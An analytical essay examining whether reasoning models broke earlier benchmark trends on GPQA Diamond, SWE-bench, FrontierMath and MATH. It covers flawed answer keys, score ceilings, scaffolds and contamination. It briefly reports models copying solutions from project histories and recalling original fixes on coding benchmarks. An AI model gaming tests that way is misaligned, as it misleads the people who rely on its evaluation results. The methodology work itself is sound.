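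Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for errors without consulting any subject experts. They used the answers of 114 models and fitted a curve to each question,

P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b)),

where P is the probability that a model of ability θ gives the official answer and σ is the logistic function, the inverse of the logit. The question's difficulty is b, and a describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The curve runs from c for very weak models to d for arbitrarily strong ones.

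On a sound question, d should be near 1. Land and Bikel fitted each question once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged it if d = 0 matched the models' answers better. That happens when stronger models choose the official answer less often than weaker ones.

The method flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions in the analysis, or 3.6%. One is about what a chemist should do before simulating how an imaginary molecule binds to a target. The official answer is to combine computer predictions with preliminary laboratory tests, while the leading alternative is to analyse all the molecule's forms and prioritise the most likely ones. Another is about which of four pitfalls in genomics most commonly cause errors that are hard to spot. The models that disagreed with the answer key included one more pitfall than the key does.

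Land and Bikel counted all six as false alarms, because strong models may have chosen wrong options that the question writers had designed to be tempting. A wrong answer key would produce the same pattern, and only a specialist could tell which explanation was correct. The 3.6% is close to the 3.5% from *FindTheFlaws*, but the two figures may refer to different questions.

*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026) gives a much higher estimate, that at least 26% of Diamond questions are defective. It is a self-published audit by an independent researcher who relied heavily on AI models to find and judge errors. A model that scores 95% would have to give the official answer to at least 21 of every 26 defective questions. It could do so only if most of the defects, such as a missing parameter, leave the intended answer recognisable, so the figure is not a usable estimate of how many official answers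 are wrong.

Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* summarises another audit, in which top models scored around 98% after the auditor removed or repaired faulty questions. The 12% in the title is the upper end of a range across several benchmarks, not the rate for Diamond. The summary also attributes an apparent ceiling of 92–93% on Diamond to faulty questions, but newer models have since passed it.

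The seven questions from *FindTheFlaws* give the best available estimate of the ceiling. A perfect solver that missed all seven would score 96.5%. If some were ambiguous and it picked the official answer half the time, it would score 98.2%.

### Scores close to the ceiling and above it

Suppose that 5% of the official answers are wrong, about ten in all, and that a model is marked wrong on all of those questions. If its score rises from 88% to 93%, its total misses fall from 24 to 14, or by about 42%. Excluding those ten questions, its mistakes fall from 14 to 4, or by about 71%. Its score corrected for the floor and the ceiling rises from 90% to 97%. On the logit scale, this correction more than doubles the gain, from 0.59 to 1.33.

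The ceiling has less effect on the leads of o1 and o3 when they are expressed in years. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the last earlier model, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 95% raises o1's lead on the corrected logit scale from 0.7 to 0.8 years, and o3's lead, using its announced score, from 1.2 to 1.6 years. In percentage points, the leads stay the same.

If the ceiling were 95%, GPT-6 Astra's 96% would be above it. The corrected score would be (96 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 101%, which has no logit. The estimated error rate may simply have been too high. With seven errors in the answer key instead of ten, 96% would be just below the ceiling.

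A model can also match the official answer to a question even when that answer is wrong. If it answered the 188 sound questions correctly and guessed on the other ten, it would match 190.5 official answers on average, or 96.2%. It might work out what the writer meant despite a typing error, or repeat a misconception that the writer shared with many textbooks. It could also have seen the official answers in training, since the questions are public.

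Looking at the faulty questions separately can help distinguish these explanations. Land and Bikel did this on tests of which answer people prefer, and found one model that agreed with 78% of the apparently wrong labels, against 38% for similar models. They suspected contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark. A comparable result on GPQA Diamond would be reason to discount a very high score, but experts would first have to settle which answers are wrong.

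Fitting a curve to the scores is an unreliable way to find the ceiling. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the eight record scores up to the end of 2025 and estimated that it would level off at 92%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had already scored 95.5% by the time the paper appeared. The S-curve fitted much better than a straight line and had no break in 2024. But it had four adjustable parameters for only eight points, so it is weak evidence that progress was continuous.

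The top models now score almost the same. On Vals AI's independent *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, only three questions separated first place from fifth in September 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the benchmark "clearly saturated".

Saturation also prevents GPQA Diamond from showing whether reasoning models brought a one-time jump in scores or a change in the rate of improvement. If the earlier trend of 16.1 points a year continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores would reach 95.5% in September 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached that score in February 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend, whereas o3 was 1.3 years ahead when OpenAI announced it. The lead seems to have shrunk, but the ceiling is 96.5%, so even a perfect solver that month would have been less than eight months ahead.

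## Scores on repairing real software

The best published scores on SWE-bench and its offshoots rose from 2% in October 2023 to 81% in November 2025, a much larger gain than on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models account for only part of this rise, although it looks like an obvious break in the trend on a graph. A good part of it came before the first reasoning model, and some of the later rise came from models that did not reason at length.

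### The tasks and the four versions

One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reports that the function kernS crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it uses a variable before giving it a value. Tests that the model never sees check that the function now returns the right expression. Across the tasks, the human repairs changed an average of 33 lines in codebases of about 3,000 files, according to Jimenez and colleagues, so much of the work is finding the code to change.

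SWE-bench Lite is a cheaper subset of 300 of the full set's 2,294 tasks, mostly self-contained bug fixes. For SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, OpenAI paid 93 software developers to look for unfair tasks. In one of these, the hidden test checked for a warning with exact wording that the user's report never mentioned. Three developers rated each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI removed a task if any one of them had a serious objection. This eliminated 68% of the tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro is a separate and harder set. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's note *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

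Scores on different versions of the benchmark are not directly comparable. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o solved 16% of the full set and 33.2% of Verified. On 5 August 2024, the top agents (models that work through a task in steps, using tools) scored 20% on the full set and 43% on Lite. Plotting that 20% next to the 49% that a model scored on Verified in October would show a jump of 29 points in eleven weeks, much of it due to the change of test.

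### The scores

A hybrid model in this table is one that can answer with or without long reasoning.

| Model | Date | Reasoning model? | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full set** | | | | |
| Claude 2 | October 2023 | No | File retrieval | 1.96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | May 2024 | No | SWE-agent | 12.47% |
| Best agent | August 2024 | No | Not stated | 20% |
| **Verified** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | No | Agentless | 33.2% |
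| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | Agentless | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | No | Prompt and two tools | 49% |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | Probably Agentless | 48.9% |
| o3, as announced | December 2024 | Yes | OpenAI's own set-up | 71.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Hybrid | Anthropic's simple scaffold | 63.7% |
| o3, as released | April 2025 | Yes | OpenAI's own set-up | 69.1% |
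| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Hybrid | Anthropic's simple scaffold | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | OpenAI's own set-up | 74.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Hybrid | Anthropic's simple scaffold | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Hybrid | Anthropic's simple scaffold | 80.9% |

The o1, o3 and GPT-5 scores come from OpenAI's announcements. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* collects the Claude scores from Anthropic's announcements and safety reports.

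Even within Verified, the companies did not all run the same tasks. Some tasks fail for technical reasons on a company's computers, and companies often leave these out. GPT-5's score covers 477 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's covers 489, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Counting the missing tasks as failures would lower GPT-5 from 74.9% to 71.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 63.7% to 62.3%. A difference of two or three points between companies is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

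### Better scaffolds with the same model

A search program selected files that shared words with the user's report, and Claude 2 wrote its patch in a single attempt, without being able to explore the code. Under one common limit on the length of the retrieved text, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks.

In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues instead let the model work in steps. It could search the code, view up to 100 lines of a file at a time, edit files and run programs, and the scaffold rejected any edit that introduced a syntax error. With the models unchanged, GPT-4 Turbo's score on the full set rose from 1.31% with file retrieval to 12.47%, and Claude 3 Opus's rose from 3.79% to 10.46%. Small details of the scaffold also had large effects. Without the special editing command, GPT-4 Turbo's score on Lite fell from 18.0% to 10.3%.

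The choice of scaffold still affected scores with stronger models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) got about 33% on Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use that model reached 62.2%. The two figures may come from different versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the 29-point gap may be due to improvement in the model.

### Better models without long reasoning

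Anthropic's October 2024 result is the most informative in the series. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet wasn't a reasoning model, yet it scored 49%, beating the previous record of 45%. Anthropic gave it a short prompt and tools for running commands and editing files, but didn't prescribe the steps. In Anthropic's tests of older models with the same prompt and tools, Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, scored 22%, and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June, scored 33%.

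That is a gain of 27 points in under eight months, with the same scaffold and no long reasoning. Anthropic's engineers noticed that the updated model corrected itself more often than older models did, and tried several solutions instead of repeating the same mistake. Reasoning training is supposed to produce the same habits.

Anthropic had designed the scaffold around the updated model, which may have put the older two at a disadvantage. The updated model also scored lower in independent testing. On Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by researchers at Princeton University, it scored 38.0% and GPT-4o scored 29.8%. If those figures are more accurate, the jump in October was smaller than in Anthropic's results.

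### Reasoning models

In OpenAI's tests using the same scaffold, Agentless, GPT-4o scored 33.2% and o1-preview scored 41.3%. The full o1 reached 48.9%. Long reasoning therefore seems to have added 8 to 16 points, though OpenAI may also have changed other things in training. Anthropic gained 16 points between June and October without long reasoning. The first reasoning models did not set a record on this benchmark, as o1 only matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

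The o3 announcement is a better candidate for a break. The model scored 71.7%, almost 23 points above the 49% that the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored two months earlier. Its lead was only 9.5 points over the 62.2% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached with an elaborate scaffold. Neither comparison is quite fair. Elaborate scaffolds often make several attempts and pick the best, which uses extra computation on each answer, much as a reasoning model does.

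The hybrid models are hard to classify. Anthropic reported the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 on this test with extended thinking, its name for long reasoning, switched off, so long reasoning while answering can't explain their gains. But both models had been trained to reason, and that training may have helped them even without extended thinking.

### Years of progress from a baseline near zero

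Only the first batch of results on the full set, from October 2023, predates the baseline cutoff of January 2024. Claude 2 scored 1.96% and GPT-3.5 scored 0.17%. The yearly rate of improvement depends on which date is used for GPT-3.5. Measured between the models' releases, in November 2022 for GPT-3.5 and July 2023 for Claude 2, the rate is 2.9 points a year. But Jimenez and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, only four weeks older than Claude 2, and using that date raises the rate to 23 points a year.

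The best agent of August 2024 scored 20%, which was 5.1 years ahead of the slower trend and 0.3 years behind the faster one. On the logit scale, it was 0.4 years behind even the slower trend, because a rise from 0.17% to 1.96% is very large in logits. No reasoning model was available yet, so the five-year "break" came before its supposed cause. That is a good reason to ignore any figure calculated from this baseline.

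A more useful baseline comes from Anthropic's reruns of Claude 3 Opus and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released before o1-preview. Anthropic tested them on SWE-bench Verified with the same scaffold. Sonnet scored 11 points higher than Opus and came out 108 days later, a rate of 37 points a year. The table shows how many months ahead of or behind that trend each later model is.

| Model | Percentage points | Logit |
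|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | 1 month ahead | On trend |
| o1 | 1 month behind | 2 months behind |
| o3, as announced | 6 months ahead | 4 months ahead |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 months ahead | On trend |
| o3, as released | 2 months ahead | On trend |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 months ahead | On trend |
| GPT-5 | On trend | 2 months behind |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 months behind | 3 months behind |

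Scores were already rising quickly before o1, and they kept rising at about the same rate until the middle of 2025. Only the announced version of o3 stands out from the earlier trend, and the version released in April 2025 was close to it.

This baseline is very short. With 500 tasks, chance alone could easily move the 11-point gain by three points in either direction, which would put the announced o3 anywhere from four to eleven months ahead. The other companies' scaffolds also differ from Anthropic's. The full set provides a rough check. The record there rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to 20% the following August, or 22 points a year. GPT-4o scored twice as high on Verified as on the full set. If other models did too, the equivalent rate on Verified would be about 45 points a year, faster than the one in the table. But most of that earlier gain came from scaffolds, so it reflects a different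 kind of progress.

### Memorised repositories

Models have almost certainly trained on the code of the 12 projects in SWE-bench, but early models showed little sign of benefiting. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, it solved 4.9% of tasks from before 2023 and 4.2% of later ones.

Later models may have memorized parts of these projects. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave models only the user's report and the project's name, without any code, and asked which file needed repair. OpenAI's o3 and other leading models named a correct file in up to 76% of Verified tasks. For seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas, the best result was 53%. An experienced contributor could also guess the right file in a familiar project, so the 76% alone is weak evidence of memorization. The gap is stronger evidence, because the other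 projects are also famous and have been public for years.

Naming a file is only the start of a repair. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the code to find out how much familiarity adds to the score itself. They renamed files, functions and other parts of each project, so a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite throughout. They also reworded the reports, changed the order of definitions and rewrote some of the code near the fault without changing what it did.

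Three models tested on all of SWE-bench Verified lost 6.0, 8.4 and 11.2 points. A fourth lost 14.4 points on 300 tasks chosen for having the strongest evidence of leaked data. The new names caused most of the drop, while rewording the reports had almost no effect. The models also used far more steps for searching and reading.

Disguised code might simply be harder to work with, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with one model, GPT-5.4-mini, on 110 tasks newer than the model. It scored 17.27% with and without the disguise. This is only limited evidence that the disguise adds no difficulty, because the model had lost about a quarter of its successes on Verified, and the same proportional loss here would have been only four or five tasks.

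The fresh tasks came from SWE-rebench, which keeps collecting new problems so that models cannot have trained on them. Its builders, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), run every model with the same minimal scaffold. They compared results on 294 tasks from 169 projects with scores on Verified, and concluded that contamination may have inflated some models' Verified scores.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

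OpenAI's screening in 2024 missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and that they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests call a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a model that fixes the problem but chooses another name fails.

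The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that were difficult for o3. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified, whereas Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5 to 10%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If nobody could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest possible honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above Claude Opus 4.5's score.

Some models passed tasks of this kind anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a detail that the report did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included that detail, which appears in the project's later release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of the original repairs from memory. Gains near the ceiling may therefore reflect better recall.

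The ceiling also affects the apparent slowdown in late 2025. On the logit scale, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 83.6% moves Claude Opus 4.5 from three months behind the old trend to five months ahead, so the end of this series can't show whether progress slowed, stayed on trend or sped up.

OpenAI recommended Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 27.4% broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. A score of 80.3% is still possible because some of the broken tasks accept incomplete repairs. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI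 finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Pro also has no scores from before reasoning models, so it would be little help in measuring the trend even if its tasks were sound.

### The gains that remain

Most of the improvement on Verified since mid-2024 remains after allowing for these objections. Leaving out all 138 audited tasks removes every flaw the audit found and leaves 362 tasks, all of which o3 solved consistently. GPT-4o solved 166 tasks on the whole of Verified, so it could have solved at most 46% of those 362.

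Familiarity with the projects doesn't explain such a difference either. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, one of the models Chen and colleagues tested, still scored 66.8% on the disguised code, twice GPT-4o's score on the original. A high score doesn't require an elaborate scaffold either. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team reported 65% with a scaffold of just 100 lines of Python, a higher score than the best public scaffold had achieved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

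The evidence for a faster rate is much weaker. Newer models have had more chance to train on the tasks and their solutions, so memorisation has probably inflated later scores more than earlier ones. Correcting for this would lower the reasoning models' scores relative to the old trend, and most of these models were already within two months of that trend. Broken tests bias the comparison the other way, but mainly above 75%, where the scores are least trustworthy. The six-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 could reflect better programming, better recall or both.

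## Scores on unpublished research-level mathematics

Models may have learned some of the answers to SWE-bench Verified in training, which makes its highest scores hard to trust. FrontierMath's problems are private, although OpenAI could see most of them. The best score on its main set rose from no more than 2% in November 2024 to 87% in June 2026. Epoch AI had corrected a large share of the problems by then. The rise looks like an enormous break in the trend, but it can't be expressed in years of earlier progress because the benchmark appeared two months after the first reasoning model.

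### How hard the problems are

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) presents a benchmark that more than 60 mathematicians helped to create. Its rule is that a solver should have less than a 1% chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics. An answer can be a whole number, a matrix or an algebraic expression. One public sample problem requires a polynomial of degree 19 with a prescribed structure. Models can write and run Python code while they work.

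Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that Tiers 1 to 3 contain 300 problems, ranging from undergraduate level to what an advanced graduate student might explore. Epoch AI finished Tier 4, a further 50 research-level problems, in mid-2025. When o3 was announced, about a quarter of the problems were in Tier 1, at the level of olympiads and undergraduate courses, and half were in Tier 2, at the level of graduate exams. Only the remaining quarter, in Tier 3, resembled a young researcher's work.

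Besiroglu and colleagues showed Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, both Fields medallists, only some of the benchmark's hardest, research-level problems. Tao called them "extremely challenging", and Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he looked at. Commentators often apply these remarks to the whole benchmark, but a model could have scored 25% by solving all of Tier 1 and nothing else.

### The scores

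In this table, "corrected" means the version that Epoch AI released in June 2026.

| Model | Date | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiers 1–3** | | | |
| Best of six models | November 2024 | Original | 2% at most |
| o3, as announced (OpenAI's figure) | December 2024 | Original | 25.2% |
| o3, as released | April 2025 | Original | About 10% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | Original | 15–19% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Original | 25–29% |
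| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | October 2025 | Original | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Corrected | 87% |
| **Tier 4** | | | |
| Best model at launch | July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Autumn 2025 | Original | 13% |
| AI co-mathematician | May 2026 | Original | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's figure) | September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

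### The disputed score for o3

The six models in the first test included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2%, against 2.0% for the best earlier model. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reproduces OpenAI's chart of the scores. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a great deal of computation on each answer. The chart also had a darker, shorter bar for o3 at about 7%, and OpenAI did not explain the difference.

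*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI published its own result for o3, about 10%, two days after OpenAI released the model in April 2025. The smaller o4-mini did better than o3.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, more computation or different problems, which could explain the gap between their scores. OpenAI's version of the test had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290, but this difference can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180 problems, o3 would have scored at least 15.5% (45 out of 290) with the same performance, even if it had failed every new problem.

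The released o3 was also a different model from the December preview, and it had done worse on ARC Prize's puzzles too.

A similar gap had already appeared with o3-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI reported 32%, while Epoch AI got 11%. Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, listed extreme computation, tools, scaffolding and majority voting as possible reasons, and was fairly sure that the public could not get such performance from the model. The test set-up may therefore roughly triple a score.

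Letting a model reason at greater length has a smaller effect. When Epoch AI allowed GPT-5 ten times as many tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), its score rose from 25% to 29%. GPT-5 had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so part of that rise was probably chance. If o3's 25.2% came from extra computation, OpenAI probably did more than raise the token limit, and may have combined many attempts.

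Epoch AI's 10% is the better figure for the frontier series because it was measured with a set-up close to the one used for the other scores. The 25.2% is evidence of what OpenAI could achieve privately at high cost. Comparing it with the earlier 2% mixes progress in models with a change in the computation used per answer.

### OpenAI's funding and access

When OpenAI announced o3's score, few people knew that the company had paid for the benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, pointed out that the first four versions of the benchmark's paper did not mention the company. An acknowledgement of OpenAI appeared on 20 December 2024, the day of the o3 announcement. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and followed rules against emailing them, but many did not know that an AI developer would receive their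 work.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied under the post that its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the o3 launch, and that it should have negotiated harder. He wrote that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and can see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI may test any model on them and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

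OpenAI staff said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide development of o1 or o3, and had not trained on anything derived from it. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this in December, because Epoch AI was still preparing the 50 withheld solutions. Glazer thought OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it.

Commenters on the post also pointed out that a developer that can run the test whenever it likes could gain an advantage without training on any of the problems. It could compare many small models and training methods and keep whatever raises the score.

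Later results show little sign of such an advantage. OpenAI has the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that uses more computation, solved eight of the 48 in two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Five of the eight were among the 20 that OpenAI could not see, so the model did better on the hidden problems (25%) than on the others (11%). The numbers are small, however, and GPT-5 Pro is a later model than o3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later led both parts of the corrected benchmark, though only OpenAI had special access.

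### What GPT-5 could solve in many attempts

By September 2025, GPT-5 led Epoch AI's ranking with 24.83%, ahead of o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and o3, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). It took almost eight months for a publicly available model to reach roughly the score that OpenAI had announced for o3.

A model's average score on a single run understates how many problems it can sometimes solve. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports another 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1 to 3. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a typical run and 46% in at least one. Including every other run on record, from any model, raised the share to 57%. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had. GPT-5 also made another 100 attempts at each of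 ten randomly chosen unsolved problems and solved none of them.

A successor to GPT-5 could thus have gained 17 points just by reliably solving problems that GPT-5 solved occasionally. Epoch AI proposed checking whether later gains came from these problems or from ones no model had solved. It regarded only the second kind of gain as a meaningful advance in capability.

### The correction of June 2026

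Epoch AI thought that about 20% of the problems were too hard for the models of October 2025, after allowing for errors in 10% of the benchmark. An early second review of a sample had found errors in about one problem in 20, but in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark, far more than Epoch AI had allowed for.

The update of 12 June, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, dealt with errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five, leaving 295. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven, leaving 43.

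The highest possible score on the original test was therefore well below 100%. If the program rejected correct solutions to all 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1 to 3, a perfect solver would have scored 57%, the same share of problems that models had solved at least once by October 2025. The match is partly a coincidence, since a model can sometimes reach the official answer to a faulty problem. But many of the problems that seemed too hard for GPT-5 were probably faulty, perhaps including some of the ten that it failed 100 more times.

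Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that repairing the benchmark raised scores across the board but changed model rankings little. The size of the increase would differ from model to model. GPT-5 scored 29% on the old version, which would be about half of the sound problems if it solved no flawed ones. Comparing that 29% directly with Claude Fable 5's 87% on the corrected version would count the repair as progress in mathematics. The highest score on the old version may have been close to the 47.6% that LLM Stats, a site that collects developers' own figures, lists for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

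### Tier 4

When Epoch AI announced Tier 4, it suggested that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score at launch, in July 2025, was about 5%, which is two or three problems.

*AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes the system that scored 48% in May 2026 by solving 23 of the 48 private problems. The system was designed to assist mathematicians. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers saw neither. The system could call its underlying model any number of times, whereas Epoch AI's usual test stops at a fixed number of tokens, so the score partly reflects extra computation.

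A month later, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4. Much of that 40-point rise may be due to the correction. If all 19 faulty problems had been among the 48 and impossible to pass, the maximum score would have been 29 out of 48, or 60%. The AI co-mathematician would then have solved 79% of the sound problems.

The 97.6% score for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Two of the 43 corrected problems are public, so the score corresponds to 40 of the remaining 41. QbitAI reports that Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

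Comparisons between models at this level depend on a handful of problems. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's announcement had listed Claude Fable 5.1's score as 87.8%, 78% and 83% at different times. The largest change was equivalent to four problems. Astra's score stayed the same.

### No earlier rate to compare with

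FrontierMath has no scores from before the January 2024 baseline cutoff, and older models tested on it later scored too close to zero to show an earlier rate of improvement.

A hypothetical score of 0% for GPT-4 in March 2023 illustrates the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored no more than 2%, so the table shows four possible scores for it in that range.

| Score assumed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Earlier rate per year | Lead of released o3 (10%) | Lead of announced o3 (25.2%) |
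|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 points | 4 years | 14 years |
| 1% | 0.8 points | 11 years | 30 years |
| 0.5% | 0.4 points | 23 years | 62 years |
| 0% | 0 points | Undefined | Undefined |

On a set of 290 problems, the difference between 0.5% and 1% is one or two correct answers. Whether the released o3 was 11 or 23 years ahead of the earlier trend depends on that difference. Converting the scores to logits doesn't help, because the baseline starts at zero and the logit of zero is undefined.

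Even the four years in the first row would be a poor lower estimate, because scores on a test this hard don't rise until models can solve some of the problems. o1-preview scored 23 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, but both scored 2% or less on FrontierMath. Earlier models could likewise have improved at mathematics for years without scoring any higher on FrontierMath.

### How fast scores rose after 2024

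The series can still show whether reasoning models improved at a steady pace once their scores rose above zero. Epoch AI's own tests on the original Tiers 1 to 3 gave scores of 2% in November 2024, about 17% for o4-mini in April 2025 and 25% for GPT-5 that August. Scores rose at a rate of 34 percentage points a year between the first two results and 26 between the last two. The uncertainty in o4-mini's score alone could account for this difference, so the results are consistent with a steady rise of about 30 points a year.

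On the logit scale, growth in the same scores slowed from 5.3 logits a year to 1.6. Most of the early rise comes from leaving the bottom of the range. Neither scale shows progress speeding up between late 2024 and August 2025, though three scores are too few to rule it out.

These rates compare one reasoning model with another. Comparing them with the years before o1 requires other tests, so Epoch AI combines FrontierMath with easier mathematics benchmarks in a single index. Its newest test, FrontierMath Erdős, also won't allow that comparison at first. The test, listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, requires proofs or disproofs of 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026, so every earlier model scores zero by definition.

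## Scores on competition mathematics

MATH scores go back to March 2021, three and a half years before the first reasoning model, so MATH, unlike FrontierMath, has an earlier rate of progress to compare against. By that comparison, o1 was between three months and a little over two years ahead of the trend. On AIME, which tests similar skills, the same calculation puts o1 about 22 years ahead. Most of the difference comes from how high scores on each test already were before o1.

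### MATH from 2021 to saturation

The best model Hendrycks and colleagues tested was a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 6.9% after extra training on mathematics. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no such training, scored 5.2%. Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that a model would have needed about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, the score of a computer science student who didn't much like mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that large gains would require new methods.

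All the scores in this table are for one attempt per problem.

| Model | Date | MATH score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, with extra training | March 2021 | 6.9% |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 8.8% |
| davinci-002 | Early 2022 | 19.1% |
| Minerva | June 2022 | 33.6% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 60.3% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 85.5% |
| o1 | September 2024 | 94.8% |

GPT-4's score comes from Anthropic's comparison table of March 2024, and the last three come from OpenAI's announcement of o1. The GPT-4o figure of 60.3% is doubtful because CodeSOTA's *MATH*, a list of published results, gives 76.6% and also cites OpenAI. A different prompt or selection of problems could explain the gap. The list has at least one error, since it shows o1's 94.8% as o1-preview's score, but if 76.6% is right, o1's gain over GPT-4o falls from 34.5 points to 18.2.

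After o1, scores had almost no room to rise. On Vals AI's *MATH 500*, an independent test on 500 of the problems, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in January 2026 with 96.4%. Grok 4 scored 96.2% and GPT-5 96.0%, a difference of two problems between first and third place. Vals AI no longer runs this test on new models.

### Minerva's jump in 2022

Early progress in the series was very uneven. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) further trained PaLM, Google's general language model, on 38.5 billion tokens, mostly from scientific papers and from mathematical web pages processed to keep their formulas intact. The resulting model, Minerva, scored 33.6%, almost four times PaLM's score.

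The improvement came from the extra training, since Minerva has the same architecture and number of parameters as PaLM. The smallest Minerva, with about 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1% and beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. With majority voting, the largest Minerva scored 50.3%, well above the 40% that had seemed to require 10³⁵ parameters.

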